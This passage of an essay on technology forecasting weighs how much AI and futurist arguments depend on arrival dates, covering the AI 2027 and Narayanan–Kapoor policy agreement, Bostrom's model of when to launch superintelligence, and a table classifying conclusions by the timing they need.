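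Epoch cites Tsiolkovsky's rockets and Arthur C. Clarke's proposal for communications satellites, made about 19 years ahead of the technology, to show that such work can succeed. Epoch admits that it selected these examples. It also claims that futurists' record "really doesn't look so bad", which is hard to reconcile with Luu's low scores for them and Mullins's results for experts. But those scores mostly measured dates, and Epoch points out that it is easier to show a plausible path to a technology than to predict when it will arrive.

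### Agreement across timelines

A joint essay in Asterisk by the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, shows how much people can agree on when their timelines differ greatly. The *AI 2027* team gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, which they define as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

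They nevertheless agree on several policies, chosen to make sense whatever the timeline. They want independent auditors to evaluate the most advanced AI systems, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough technical expertise to follow the industry. They think current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They also want governments to watch for any company that is rapidly improving its AI in secret.

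These policies make sense on both short and long timelines, for much the same reason as Mosca's test. They take time to set up, they cost little compared with the harm they might prevent, and most are useful for existing AI. The essay doesn't propose anything as costly as a halt to AI development, which would be much harder to justify to someone who expects no crisis for decades.

Some disagreements about AI would remain even if everyone knew when strong AGI would arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with *AI 2027* that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend. But they expect other methods of control to help manage AI's effects, while *AI 2027* predicts that those methods will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Knowing that strong AGI would arrive in 2040 wouldn't show which prediction is right.

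Their shared predictions have done worse than the policies they agreed on. In 2025 they agreed that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By December 2026, AI's mathematical proofs had already made that look wrong. People with opposing views can evidently make the same mistake, so their agreement on a date is not strong evidence that the date is right.

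In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, an earlier reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, asks what people should do if a crisis is 25, 50, 100 or even 200 years away. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to plan that far ahead. They compare it to planning at the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. The AI Futures Project answers by listing four problems that we wish earlier generations had tackled: climate change, government debt, antibiotic resistance and expensive housing.

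Both comparisons are fair, but they apply to different kinds of preparation. Carbon dioxide, debt and resistant bacteria build up, so earlier action would have left a smaller problem. A law on power station safety would have been little use in 1780, because nobody knew what a power station would be like. A writer who wants people to prepare now for a distant technology should be able to show that the work will keep its value until the technology arrives. Good public institutions and long-lasting secrets probably pass this test, but detailed rules for machines that nobody can yet describe probably don't.

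### When the date carries the argument

Some arguments depend almost entirely on timing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers how long humanity should wait before launching a superintelligence that might kill everyone. He counts only the interests of people who already exist. He compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will eventually die if nothing changes, and a superintelligence might cure ageing and disease.

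His first model compares launching now with never launching. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it, if their death rate stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *P* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *P*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true if *P* is below about 97%. This doesn't mean that a 97% risk is acceptable. It shows how much weight the extra 1,360 years have in the calculation, and Bostrom goes on to more cautious models, including one in which people value additional years less the more they have.

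If research makes the launch safer over time, waiting may be better. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *k* the proportion by which research cuts the risk each year. In the simplest version of the model, waiting a little longer raises life expectancy as long as

*kP* + *m*₁ > *m*₀(1 − *P*).

Delaying the launch mainly makes it safer, but some people who would have benefited from a successful launch die before it happens. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 19%, which takes about nine years from a starting risk of 50%. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and safety research progresses slowly.

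Because nobody can launch such a system yet, he then considers scenarios in which it becomes possible now or in 5, 10 or 20 years. He often recommends a short pause at that point, because researchers will learn most about safety when they can study the real system. In many cases, he also finds that people would benefit from reaching that point sooner. In one case where the system would otherwise be ready in five years, the best launch date is only 1.3 years away. He calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning fast development followed by a short pause before launch.

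Bostrom's argument for hurrying would make little sense to somebody who expects superintelligence in 200 years, because people now alive can benefit only if it arrives in their lifetimes. At a constant death rate of 1 in 40 per year, about 61% of them would still be alive in 20 years, 8% in 100 years and 0.7% in 200. In reality nobody would survive 200 years without better medicine, because death rates rise with age. A writer who doesn't settle when superintelligence will arrive therefore can't use this argument.

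The order of inventions matters here too. Suppose people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI at about the same risk of dying as they now face in less than ten years. Bostrom thinks a much longer delay might then make sense.

The importance of the date also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom notes that in a 2003 paper he counted future generations too, and found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made an existential catastrophe less likely. On that view, a few centuries matter little compared with the billions of years that humanity might survive. A writer who counted only people alive today could treat the date as decisive while making the same forecasts.

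Critics have attacked the 2026 argument on moral grounds. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, reads it as mostly a case for speeding up AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he warned that it left out important factors needed to decide which timeline was best overall. Those include the interests of future generations.

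### What each conclusion requires

The table sorts some of the conclusions that writers have drawn about future technology by what they require a forecaster to know about time.

| Conclusion | Requires | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no civilisations mature, almost none of those that do simulate their ancestors, or we are almost certainly simulated | No date | Bostrom's formula contains only proportions and numbers of simulations |
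| Molecular factories would make goods for little more than the cost of energy, cooling and materials | No date | This follows from how the factories would work |
| Organisations should start replacing the encryption on ten-year secrets | A range | The threat must have a high enough chance of arriving within 17 years, if replacement takes seven |
| Governments should require audits of advanced AI and protect whistleblowers | A range | These measures are useful now and worth their cost on both short and long timelines |
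| Funders should speed up a defence relative to the weapon it stops | An order | The defence has to be ready first |
| A cure for ageing would make it less costly to delay superintelligence | An order | The cure has to come before the launch |
| The first country with molecular factories could dominate the others | A speed | A lead of two years is decisive only if production grows very fast |
| Automated AI research would lead to starships within a few years | A speed | Experiments and construction must not take much longer than that |
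| Settling the galaxy is urgent for people now alive | A date | Karnofsky grants that a much longer wait makes it less urgent for them |
| People should hurry towards superintelligence to save those now alive | A date | It has to arrive in their lifetimes |
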